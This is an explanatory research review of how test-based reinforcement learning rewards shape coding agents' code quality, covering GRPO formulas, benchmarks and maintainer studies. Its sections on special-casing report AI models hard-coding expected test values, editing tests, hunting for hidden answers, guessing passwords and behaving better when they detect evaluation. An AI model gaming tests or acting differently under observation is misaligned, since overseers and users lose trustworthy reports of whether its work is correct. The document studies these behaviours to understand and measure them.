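Pass rates matter more than initial frequency for whether training can make a model abandon good coding habits. If one kind of solution is merely more common at the start, training can only strengthen the model's existing preference for it, as when hard-coding grows from three quarters of the passing solutions to nearly nine tenths. A model that usually writes well-structured code would stop doing so only if poorly structured code passed more often, at least on some of the training tasks.

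Under the same formulas, good structure becomes more common when it passes more often. If the pass rates in derivation (c) were reversed, with 60% for the shared parser and 50% for hard-coding, the shared parser would start out outnumbered 3 to 1 but draw level at about t = 11. By t = 20 it would account for about 71% of attempts. This is a mathematical form of the argument that good structure is worth the effort on long tasks.

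Before reinforcement learning begins, researchers could check which condition holds by grouping a model's attempts at each training task by structure and comparing the groups' pass rates on that task.

### Where real training departs from the formulas

The derivations treat each solution as if the model could adjust its probability independently. In a real model, the same parameters determine the probability of every solution, so reinforcing one changes the probability of others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) measured this effect on mathematics problems by checking whether an update that favours one correct solution would also favour another. Solutions that used the same method reinforced each other much more strongly than solutions that used different methods.

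If programming styles behave the same way, reinforcing one hard-coded solution would make other hard-coded solutions more likely. The model might also carry the habit over to other tasks, so that a shortcut that works on thousands of small bug fixes appears in large features, where it works badly. Good habits could carry over too. Huang and colleagues compared solutions to the same problem, so how much habits carry over between coding tasks is still a guess.

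A KL penalty may also be less protective than derivation (a) suggests. Huang and colleagues prove that it can't preserve several strategies if the best one's lead in reward is large enough relative to the penalty's strength. In their experiments, accuracy eventually collapsed under five common training recipes, two of which included a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

Sampling noise matters because each group contains only a few rollouts. If 12.5% of attempts use a shared parser, a group of eight will contain none of them about 34% of the time, since 0.875⁸ ≈ 0.34. Training on that group then has no shared-parser solution to reinforce, however good it would have been. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a small population. The noise is more likely to eliminate rare styles, whether their structure is good or bad, and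 rewards alone cannot bring back a style that the model no longer produces.

Many recipes use no KL penalty. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that the penalty makes sense when the reward comes from a learned model, which may be accurate only on outputs similar to those it was trained on. A rule-based check doesn't have that problem, and dropping the penalty saves memory and computation. But derivation (a) relied on the penalty to keep the mix of passing solutions unchanged.

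Even a strong penalty often keeps the model close to a reference model that has already been through SFT. Dong and colleagues, for example, start reinforcement learning from SFT checkpoints. If the SFT examples were mostly machine-written and chosen because they ran, the penalty would preserve the habits in those examples and would not restore what the model had learned from human code and then lost during SFT.

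### GRPO's length bias

GRPO in its original form treats passing solutions differently depending on the length of the response. Liu and colleagues trace this to a step that divides each response's contribution to the update by its number of tokens. If two responses pass, one with 10,000 tokens and the other with 40,000, both have the same advantage, but each token in the shorter one gets four times as much weight. This favours short responses among those that pass, and long responses among those that fail, because the penalty is spread over more tokens.

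Liu and colleagues proposed a corrected version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), that removes this division. It also removes the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to tasks that nearly every attempt passes or nearly every attempt fails. When they trained a small model on mathematics problems, the correction made its wrong answers much shorter. They also examined five popular open-source implementations of PPO, an older method on which GRPO is based, and found the same length bias in all of them.

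*RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports a similar analysis, along with experiments in which training on both correct and incorrect responses led to longer outputs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends Dr. GRPO as a small change when a model's responses keep getting longer but its accuracy does not improve.

This bias favours short rollouts, which don't necessarily produce short code. A rollout includes everything the model writes, including its reasoning and the commands it runs, and the final patch may be a small part of that. An agent that quickly pastes the same 20 lines into five files could have a short rollout and a bloated patch, while an agent that reads widely before writing one small shared function could have a long rollout and a small patch. So the bias might discourage the exploration that good design needs, or it might discourage rambling. Liu and colleagues studied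 mathematics, where there is no patch to measure.

### Rewards for passing some of the tests

A pass-rate reward scores a solution by the fraction of tests it passes, so the model can learn even when every attempt fails at least one test. But all solutions that pass every test still score 1, whatever their structure.

A finer-grained reward doesn't reliably produce more correct code either. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, compared pass-rate and pass-or-fail rewards on programming problems, using four combinations of model and training method and no KL penalty. In three of the four, the share of problems solved on the first attempt differed by at most 0.3 percentage points between the two rewards. In the other, the pass-rate reward did 2.2 points worse. Li and colleagues found that the pass-rate reward can reinforce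 brute-force solutions and code fitted to the tests, because these may pass most of the tests without being close to correct.

The problem is worse for agents working in real repositories, where most tests only check that existing features still work. If 95 of 100 tests already pass, an agent that changes nothing scores 0.95, while one that adds the requested feature but breaks ten old tests scores 0.90. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that training on the raw pass rate soon collapsed.

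Their alternative groups tests that pass and fail together, then gives more weight to groups that fewer kinds of patch can pass. Training with it raised performance on SWE-bench Verified to 38.3%, from 34.6% with a pass-or-fail reward. But the weights still depend entirely on test results, so two final patches that pass every test get the same score however they are organised.

Partial credit could still affect structure indirectly. Suppose one agent runs out of time halfway through building a shared parser, before any of it works, and another has hard-coded enough cases to pass 70% of the tests. A pass-or-fail reward would give both 0. A pass-rate reward would score the hard-coded attempt higher, even if the parser was closer to a complete solution.

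## Whether agents write code that fits only the tests

A pass-or-fail reward should make bad code more common if bad code passes more often, and special-casing is the clearest way for that to happen. Special-casing means writing code that handles the tested inputs and not the general problem. Take the search tool that crashes on files whose text encoding it cannot read, and suppose the only test of the fix uses one such file, called `bad_encoding.py`. Here are two possible fixes:

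```python
# Special-cased
def should_skip(path):
    return path.name == "bad_encoding.py"

# General
def should_skip(path):
    try:
        path.read_text(encoding="utf-8")
    except UnicodeDecodeError:
        return True
    return False
```

Both versions pass the test. In use, the special-cased version would let the tool crash on every other unreadable file, and would skip a readable file with the same name as the one in the test.

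Special-casing has no advantage here because the general fix is easy. It helps when the agent cannot find a general solution or when the test itself is wrong. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it reported that the model occasionally wrote code that returned the expected test values directly, or changed the tests to match its code. This typically happened after several failed attempts at a general solution, for example when the tests conflicted with one another.

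### Tests that no correct solution can pass

One way to measure this tendency is to give agents tests that they cannot pass while following the written specification. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) does this by altering the tests for tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems. One version changes a single expected value, so that a function meant to return 4 must return 5. The other adds a contradictory copy of an existing test, so that the same call must return two different values.

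The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. Their instructions were to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. Any pass meant that the agent had violated the specification.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the LiveCodeBench tasks with one changed value, it passed only 2.9%. Newer models have since replaced all the ones in the study, so these rates are out of date.

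Special-casing accounts for only part of these rates. On the SWE-bench tasks with one changed value, OpenAI's models special-cased most of the time, while the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. Some agents used more elaborate tricks that interfered with how the tests compared results.

Cheating rates also depended heavily on the agent's instructions and on whether it could see the tests. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the equivalent SWE-bench tasks, giving GPT-5 a way to stop and ask for human help cut its rate from 54% to 9%, though the same option did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but agents then solved fewer of the unaltered tasks. So these models could avoid cheating, and often did when the prompt made clear that an honest failure was acceptable.

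A pass-or-fail reward gives no credit for an honest failure. Suppose a flawed task like these is in a training set, and two of eight rollouts pass by special-casing the tests. The mean reward is 0.25, so under the simple form of GRPO each special-cased rollout gets an advantage of +0.75. The six honest failures get −0.25 each, even if they include a correct report that the test is wrong. This is a prediction from the formula, since Zhong and colleagues tested finished models and did not train any.

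### Rates in Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 compares the two models with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It defines hard-coding as returning expected values directly and special-casing as writing any solution that isn't general enough, but its reported rates combine the two.

| Measure | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
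| Selected coding problems, classifier | 44% | 9% | 4% |
| Selected coding problems, hidden tests | 23% | 13% | 12% |
| Impossible tasks, plain request | 78% | 51% | 51% |
| Impossible tasks, request for a general solution | 80% | 19% | 7% |
| First training environment, classifier | 54% | 15% | 13% |
| Second training environment, classifier | 4% | 2% | 2% |

Anthropic chose the coding problems because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had tended to special-case them, which biases that comparison against the older model. An automatic classifier that reads the model's output flagged 44% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions, while hidden tests flagged only 23%. Hidden tests can miss a special case that none of them exercises, and they can also flag ordinary bugs.

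The impossible tasks looked like ordinary user requests but had a hidden flaw, such as a bug in a test. In one, the user wanted a function that integrates a formula over a range, and the fourth of four tests expected the wrong answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a correct solution, failed to make the fourth test pass, and then hard-coded answers for all four. These special cases broke the working code. The version Anthropic printed returns 1/3 for x² over any range, although the integral from 0 to 2 is 8/3. When the prompt asked for a general solution with no hard-coded tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still special-cased the fourth test. Claude Opus 4, given the same prompt, told the user that the test was wrong.

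Between these generations, Anthropic closed loopholes in its training environments, made the reward harder to exploit and monitored training more closely. The drop fits the idea that special-casing depends on what training rewards. But Anthropic made these changes together and also changed the models, so the figures can't show how much of the drop came from the reward.

*Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports hacking rates of 37.5% on impossible coding problems and 20.0% when the prompt discouraged hacking. It describes these rates as lower than those of all previous models. But Claude Sonnet 4 had already reached 7% with a similar prompt on the problems Anthropic used in 2025, so the 2026 problems were probably different, which would mean the two years' rates aren't comparable.

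Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, covers a different kind of cheating, in which the model seeks answers, reference solutions or hidden tests outside the task's own materials. A classifier found attempts in roughly 20% of training rollouts in one group of environments. In a large family of coding environments, only about 0.06% of rollouts earned a reward this way, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. The classifier doesn't count code that special-cases tests the model was allowed to see, so these numbers can't be compared with the 2025 ones.

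According to the same card, some tasks that trained the model to use a computer's graphical interface showed a login screen without supplying a password, and rewarded the model for guessing one. Anthropic then built new tasks that didn't reward guessing, and the model guessed passwords there too. This suggests that rewarded shortcuts can spread to tasks that don't reward them. However, every released Claude model that Anthropic tested also guessed passwords, so this result doesn't show how much the flawed tasks contributed.

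There is less evidence about Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran the model in an environment built to tempt models into a shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told at the start of the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1's rates were 57% and 53%. On a separate programming task with a weak grader, Fable 5.2 tailored some of its optimisations to the evaluation data, which is close to special-casing. These results came from only a couple of days' work, and peralice describes them as very tentative.

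If a model behaves better when it detects a test, a low measured rate of bad behaviour may understate the rate in ordinary use. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a version of the same model, a judge linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made. Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the behaviour better or worse. The audit also covered many situations besides coding.

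### When the agent cannot see the scoring tests

An agent can write special cases only for inputs it knows about or can guess. When the reward also depends on hidden tests, special-casing the visible ones may not increase the reward.

The Qwen team's audit in *The Verification Horizon* is consistent with this. It flagged 30% of Qwen-Turbo's training rollouts for overfitting to the visible tests, and those rollouts passed 51.62% of the time, compared with 59.99% for all rollouts. The unflagged rollouts must therefore have passed about 63.6% of the time.

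The label covers code that branches on test file names, sample inputs, expected strings or other conditions specific to the visible tests. The team calls such behaviour "hacking-susceptible", and some of the code may be legitimate. In one flagged rollout, an agent working on a date library added a branch for the default settings because the existing tests expected calendar arithmetic there. The agent may have been fitting the tests or learning from them how the library should behave.

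The negative association suggests that overfitting to the visible tests does not reliably earn the reward when hidden tests decide it. In contrast, retrieving an existing solution, such as the published fix, was associated with success. This happened in 4.32% of rollouts, and 72.34% of those passed.

Overfitted rollouts still succeeded about half the time. Multiplying the rates shows that about 15.5% of all rollouts were both overfitted and successful, which is roughly 26% of the successful ones. If training discarded the failures and kept everything else in proportion, the overfitted share would fall only from 30% to 26%.

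The lower pass rate could still come from agents overfitting more on hard tasks. In the invented numbers below, overfitting raises the pass rate by ten points on both easy and hard tasks, yet the averages almost exactly match those for Qwen.

| | Overfitted rollouts that pass | Other rollouts that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 45 of 50 (90%) | 360 of 450 (80%) |
| Hard tasks | 110 of 250 (44%) | 85 of 250 (34%) |
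| All tasks | 155 of 300 (51.7%) | 445 of 700 (63.6%) |

In this example, GRPO would tend to reinforce overfitting despite the lower overall average. The same totals could also come from other invented numbers in which overfitting does harm on every task.

To study shortcuts such as looking up the fix, the Qwen team trained Qwen-Turbo with and without a monitor that lowered the reward for suspicious ways of obtaining information. Without the monitor, a growing share of successful attempts relied on such shortcuts as training went on. By the end, averaged across three versions of SWE-bench, the model trained without the monitor passed in 28.57% of attempts using a shortcut of the kind the monitor penalized, and in 40.22% without one. For the model trained with the monitor, the figures were 0.56% and 60.53%.

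The two kinds of pass add up to the ordinary benchmark score, which was about 69% for the model trained without the monitor and 61% for the one trained with it. The model that relied more on shortcuts would therefore have ranked higher on a leaderboard. The same kind of monitor was used in training and in measuring the result, so the monitored model may have learned some shortcuts that the monitor missed. Even so, this is good evidence that a test-based reward can teach a model to cheat when cheating helps it pass. It doesn't show that the reward teaches special-casing, which was associated with lower success.

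### Wrong behaviour and poor structure

Special-casing is a fault in the code's behavior. The special-cased `should_skip` gives the wrong answer for a second unreadable file, so a test containing such a file would catch it. The integration function fails on x² over a different range. Code that handles only the tested inputs will fail on some other input, and the remedy is to find that input and add it to the tests.

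Code can pass any number of behavioural tests and still be poorly structured. Suppose the agent writes the correct encoding check but pastes it into five parts of the search tool. The tool skips every unreadable file and searches every readable one, just as it would if the check were in one shared function, so no test of its behaviour can distinguish the two versions. The difference appears only when somebody has to change the check and misses one of the copies.

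The same goes for the version of the search tool that hard-codes Python, which handles every input correctly at the first step. Anthropic uses "hard-coding" for a kind of wrong behaviour, so this case is different.

For some patches, only a close look shows whether the behavior is wrong or just the structure. *The Verification Horizon* notes that fixes for one bug can range from repairing its cause to superficially suppressing the symptom, and that all of them may pass the tests. If an agent fixes the search tool by ignoring every error when reading a file, the tool will also silently skip files it lacks permission to open. That is wrong if users expect a warning, and a test could check for one. If the agent instead handles only the right error but repeats the code in five places, only the structure is at fault. When maintainers reject patches that pass the tests, they find both functional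 failures and poor structure.

Better hidden tests can remove any advantage special-casing has during training, but they don't directly discourage duplicated or tangled code. A model could therefore stop special-casing entirely while its code became more repetitive, and the falling rates in Anthropic's 2025 figures would not show the added repetition.

### Tests that reject correct code

Making tests stricter can also go wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer coding tasks drawn from the histories of real projects. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents and a researcher then judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while a separate review, with five software engineers on each task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks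 are broken and withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark.

The tests often required implementation details that were missing from the prompt, so they rejected many correct solutions. OpenAI attributes this to the fact that programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, not to accept every valid way of making it. Other tests covered too little of the requested feature, which let incomplete solutions pass.

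The Qwen team found similar problems in its own training tasks, which also come from pull requests. One task's description was little more than a request for code to delete a dataset, but the test required an output message with a spelling mistake, so a program that spelled the message correctly would fail.

When a task's test contains a mistake, a model that can't see the test will probably fail every attempt. GRPO then gives every attempt an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. If the model can see the test, only attempts that copy the mistake will earn a reward. The Qwen team used an AI judge to filter out tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests. Training on the remaining tasks improved results on two SWE-bench variants and made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

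Overly strict tests could also affect structure. Suppose the search tool's original code has a helper called `parse_python`, and a hidden test calls it by name. An agent that built a shared parser interface without a function of that name would fail, even if its tool gave the right output for every file, so the reward would penalize the better design. If the original code instead had a well-designed shared function and the test called that, an agent that pasted the same code into several places would fail. OpenAI's audit counted faults in the tests but did not compare the structure of the solutions those tests rejected, so it doesn't show which case is more common.

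## How test-passing patches fare with maintainers and in real projects

A patch can also pass the tests even though the project would reject it. To find out how often this happens, METR showed test-passing patches from SWE-bench Verified to maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts. Other researchers have tracked agents' patches after projects merged them, or measured how codebases changed after their developers started using agents.

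### METR's blind review

METR recruited four active maintainers for its study, published in March 2026. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (which generates documentation) and one on pytest (which runs tests). They reviewed 296 patches that AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

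The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They worked on GitHub, in a private copy of the project as it stood at the time of the issue. For each patch, they either accepted it or requested changes and gave a main reason. METR had not prompted the agents to write proper tests, so it asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents, and otherwise to review as they normally would.

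Maintainers don't always agree with one another or with their project's past decisions. To measure this, METR had maintainers review 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over details.

METR therefore judged the models against 68%, not 100%. Suppose maintainers accept 34 out of 100 patches by a model. They would accept 68 out of 100 human patches, so the model does half as well:

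```
34% / 68% = 50%
```

After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below test scores (standard error 2.7 points). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed the tests.

The calculation assumes that maintainers would also have rejected every patch that failed the tests. That seems fair, because when they looked at 31 failing patches for 27 issues, they found a valid patch for only one issue. The adjustment is less certain, because maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, since their own projects contain that code. This would have raised the 68% and made the models look worse by comparison.

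### Poor code and broken code

Maintainers in METR's study could reject a patch for poor code quality, such as verbosity or ignoring the project's standards, but also because it did not fix the issue or broke other code. The last two are faults in behaviour that the tests had missed, so a rejected patch isn't necessarily badly written.

METR's chart of these reasons shows that successive models improved in different ways. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the tests without fixing the issue. Claude Opus 4 got only a few more accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many patches that would once have failed the tests now worked and had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality.

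GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. But METR's data include 61 passing patches from GPT-5 and 60 from Claude Opus 4, so a pass-or-fail reward on these tasks would have scored those two models almost equally.

METR also estimated the task length, in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5, this was 39 minutes when success meant passing the tests, but 2 minutes when it meant maintainer approval. For Claude Opus 4, it fell from 35 minutes to 4. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because most tasks in the benchmark have similar lengths, but the drop is large for every model.

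It is harder to tell whether the gap between test scores and merge rates is growing. Merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR counted only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

METR lists several limits to the study. Each agent had only one attempt, and the maintainers could not run the project's automated checks, which usually test a patch and inspect its formatting. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and developers have released several generations of models since.

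The human patches in METR's sample were also small, changing about 17 lines on average. Changes of that size rarely require a new interface or a reorganised module, so the study is much better evidence of how well agents fit small fixes into an existing design than of how well they design software.

### Larger changes

METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller study, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large projects. The human patches for these tasks changed more than 500 lines on average. Claude passed the hidden tests 38% of the time. METR researchers, not maintainers, reviewed 15 of its patches and found none ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests.

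All four passing patches needed more tests. Three had inadequate documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable. The original maintainers took 1.3 hours on average to write each patch from scratch.

In one of the tasks, the agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text by counting visible characters. An emoji may be several units long in memory but should count as one character. The human programmer called a function that the library already had for counting such characters. The agent wrote a new helper to find the boundaries between them, and then included this check:

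```javascript
count = breaks.length + 1;
if ( count === 0 ) {
	return '';
}
```

`breaks` is a list, so its length is never negative, `count` is always at least 1, and the code inside the `if` can never run. No test of the function's output can detect this dead code, but anyone who maintains the function has to read it and work out that it does nothing. The agent's new helper is easier to defend, because the agent needed the positions of the boundaries as well as their number.

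METR found that most problems were about as common in passing patches as in failing ones. Two of the nine patches with verbose or brittle code passed the tests, compared with two of the six without it. The better code therefore passed slightly more often, and training would favour it if that pattern held. But a single patch could have reversed the result, and the patches came from different tasks.

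### FrontierCode

FrontierCode is an attempt to grade patches automatically by maintainers' standards. Lu and colleagues worked with maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each of the 150 tasks in the first version. For every task, the maintainers listed the criteria a patch must meet before they would merge it. A patch that fails any criterion marked as a blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

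The benchmark uses different checks for different kinds of criteria. Hidden tests check the patch's behaviour. If a valid solution uses different function names from the reference, a language model can adapt the tests so that the patch isn't penalised for its names. The benchmark also runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail, since a test that passes without the fix does not check the fix. Other rules limit which files a patch may touch and how many lines it may change. A language model reviews the patch for properties such as readability and sound design, following written instructions.

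An agent can therefore lose all its points on a task because of structure alone. In the `LOG_WARNING()` task, a blocker required using the helper for whole messages, so a patch that printed exactly the right text but bypassed the helper scored zero.

At the benchmark's launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest scores: 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on October 27, introduced a harder version with tasks from 55% more repositories and 43% more blockers. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. These are some of the scores:

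| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 points |

These models are about 10 points apart on version 1.1 and about 28 points apart on version 2.0. Models that score similarly on smaller tasks with looser criteria can therefore differ widely when the standards are stricter.

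A model could, for example, score 45.5% by clearing every blocker on half of the tasks and meeting 91% of the weighted criteria on those, so the score is not the percentage of patches that maintainers would merge.

A low score also doesn't necessarily mean poor structure, because many criteria concern correct behaviour. The new version puts more emphasis on what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, if the prompt describes a bug that also exists in a related part of the code, the agent should fix both. Cognition also expects agents to reuse existing abstractions and follow a project's conventions without being told. The overall score combines all these criteria, so it can't show how often a model's code works but is badly organised.

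Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in which abilities the benchmark rewards. Cognition said in its June announcement that it did not plan to publish the tasks. Withholding them keeps them out of other models' training data but makes the grading hard for outsiders to check. The research group Epoch AI lists results for the previous version, but these come from Cognition's own leaderboard, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

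### Fixes after a merge

A maintainer who merges a patch expects it to work well in the project. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) searched for later patches that repaired merged ones. The study covered 6,774 patches by five coding agents and 5,044 by people, all merged into popular GitHub projects between December 2024 and July 2025.

A later patch was a candidate fix if the project merged it within 30 days, it was labeled "fix", and it changed at least one of the same files as the earlier patch. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether each candidate repaired the specific change the earlier patch had made. In a check by one of the researchers, 90% of the fixes the model had confirmed were genuine.

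For the main comparison, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used only patches from the same period with a full 30 days of follow-up. Confirmed fixes followed 74 of 2,012 agent patches (3.68%) and 95 of 4,063 human patches (2.34%). The odds of a fix are the number of patches that needed one divided by the number that did not:

```
Agents:  74 / 1,938 = 0.038
Humans:  95 / 3,968 = 0.024
Ratio:   about 1.6
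```

When agent and human patches were compared only within the same project, the ratio was 1.62 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Agent patches therefore probably need fixing more often, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Fixes are rare for both groups, and the raw rates differ by about 13 fixes per 1,000 merged patches.

This is better evidence about bugs than about structure, because a fix made within a month usually repairs something that went wrong quickly. But duplicated code may cause no trouble until someone has to change it a year later. The search also missed repairs that touched only other files.

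Lighter review could explain part of the difference. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite another study in which 61.4% of agent pull requests had no recorded human review. If people check agents' patches less closely than human-written ones before merging them, more of the agents' faults will get through, even if agents and people make mistakes equally often.

The agent that wrote the original patch also opened the fix in 69.6% of cases. People opened 27.4% of the fixes, and other agents opened the rest. This somewhat supports the view that agents will maintain agent-written code, at least when the repair is made soon after the patch. The figures don't measure how much human effort the repairs took, since a person may have found the fault and told the agent what to do.

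### Codebases after adopting agents

Individual patches can look acceptable while the codebase gets worse. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Developers can save instructions for Cursor in a project's repository, so the date of the first instruction file shows roughly when they began using it. Most projects adopted it between August 2024 and March 2025.

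They compared these projects with 1,380 similar ones that had not adopted Cursor, using a method called difference-in-differences. If complexity rises in both groups over the same months, only the extra rise among the adopters counts as an effect of Cursor. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. This gain disappeared after two months, but static-analysis warnings rose by 30% and cognitive complexity by 41%, and those increases lasted. Cognitive complexity is similar to cyclomatic complexity but counts nested conditions more heavily, because they are harder to follow. A further analysis suggested that the extra warnings and complexity slowed later development, though this finding comes from statistical modelling, not from an experiment in which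 people made the same change in two versions of the code.

Both measures are totals for the whole project, so they rise as a project grows, even if the new code is as good as the old. After controlling for growth, He and colleagues still found about 9% more complexity. Much of the 41% therefore seems to come from developers producing more code. A larger codebase is still harder to maintain, but its size doesn't show that agents organise code badly.

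Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, asked whether written instructions make a difference. They examined open-source projects that had started accepting work from autonomous agents, and divided them by whether the repository contained any instructions or settings for AI tools. These files might set out coding standards, describe the architecture or define reusable commands. The main comparison covers projects where an agent was the first AI tool:

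| Change after adopting agents | No AI instructions in the repository | AI instructions in the repository |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity | +52.7% | +26.7% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +24.1% | +14.0% |
| Share of lines that are duplicated | +15.4% | +14.2% |
| Commits per month | +37.6% | +27.5% |
| Lines added per month | +48.1% | +68.7% |

In projects with instructions, complexity rose about half as much, even though the rate at which developers added lines rose more, so larger codebases can't explain the worse result in projects without instructions. If the instructions caused the difference, much of the extra complexity came from agents not knowing how a project's code should be written, as the OpenAI team found when it moved its decisions into the repository.

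Duplication, however, rose almost equally in both groups. Of these measures, it most directly reflects a failure of abstraction, because programmers could often have put the repeated code in one shared place. General instructions may do more to keep functions simple than to make agents look for code to reuse.

The difference in complexity may also be partly due to chance. On the logarithmic scale that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used, the estimated rises are 0.423 and 0.236, with standard errors of 0.118 and 0.077, so each group's rise is well established. But if the two estimates are independent, the gap of 0.187 between them has a standard error of about 0.141, which puts it only 1.3 standard errors from zero.

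The projects with instructions were also more popular, with a median of 174 GitHub stars compared with 55 for the others. Better-run teams may both write instructions and review code more carefully. The study classified projects by what their repositories contained in November 2025, so some teams may have added the files long after they started using agents. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present their results as a source of hypotheses, not as proof that instructions help.

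*Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, October 2026) reports more reassuring results from older projects. It measured 25 Java and 25 Python projects in 2021, before ChatGPT; in 2024, when developers may have been using language models; and in 2026, when the projects showed traces of coding agents. Quality was largely stable, with no consistent change in complexity, bugs or security problems.

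In the agent period, the density of code smells (patterns that often indicate poor design) fell, as did the estimated time needed to fix maintainability problems relative to the size of the code. The projects' structural growth also generally slowed, most clearly in the number of files.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the Cursor study. In a growing project, code smells per line can fall while the total rises. The studies also covered different kinds of projects. Half of the Cursor adopters had three contributors or fewer, whereas Marchezan and colleagues chose long-lived projects, which often have settled designs for agents to copy and experienced maintainers who reject poor patches. Marchezan and colleagues also had no comparison group of similar projects that avoided agents. Quality might have improved even more without agents, or agents might have written too little of the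 code to affect the averages.

### Why these studies cannot isolate the training reward

When a project adopts an agent, its developers start relying on a model's code, but they may also add more features, review each change less carefully and give the model vague instructions. Cursor's users could choose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the 41% rise in complexity is an average across models with different training. A model that had never gone through reinforcement learning might have caused a similar rise.

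The human side of the comparison may also include AI-written code. Takerngsaksiri et al. acknowledge that some patches in their human group may be unmarked agent work. He et al. expect that developers who had not adopted Cursor were already combining their own code with code from earlier AI tools. This would tend to make agent and human code look more alike, and the problem will get worse as more developers use agents.

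Comparisons between models are more relevant to the question about training, but they also vary too many things at once to isolate the effect of pass-or-fail rewards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than Claude Opus 4 with METR's maintainers, mainly because of its code quality, and it passed slightly more tests. This counts against the idea that better test results must come with worse code. It doesn't show that pass-or-fail training is harmless, because Anthropic may have used different SFT examples for the newer model or rewarded good code directly. The difference between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 is also hard to attribute to pass-or-fail training, because the models come from companies with different data, rewards and training methods.

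FrontierCode scores finished models too, so a rise from one release to the next could come from any stage of training. METR, Cognition and the researchers who studied real projects did not compare any model before and after reinforcement learning.

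## Whether agent-written code makes later changes harder

Several research groups have tested how hard agent-written code is to change by giving agents a series of tasks on one codebase, each starting from the result of the last. Agents do badly on these series, and their code usually gets messier as they go. The experiments that come closest to testing whether the mess causes the failures suggest that broken behaviour is a bigger problem than the mess.

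### What happens as agents extend their own programs

SlopCodeBench, the source of the code-search example, has 36 problems, each with three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and the files it left at the previous one, but no record of its earlier reasoning. The specification describes only what the program should do, so the agent must choose the internal structure. The agent never sees the tests. Orlanski and colleagues ran 15 models in Python and prompted them only for a complete solution.

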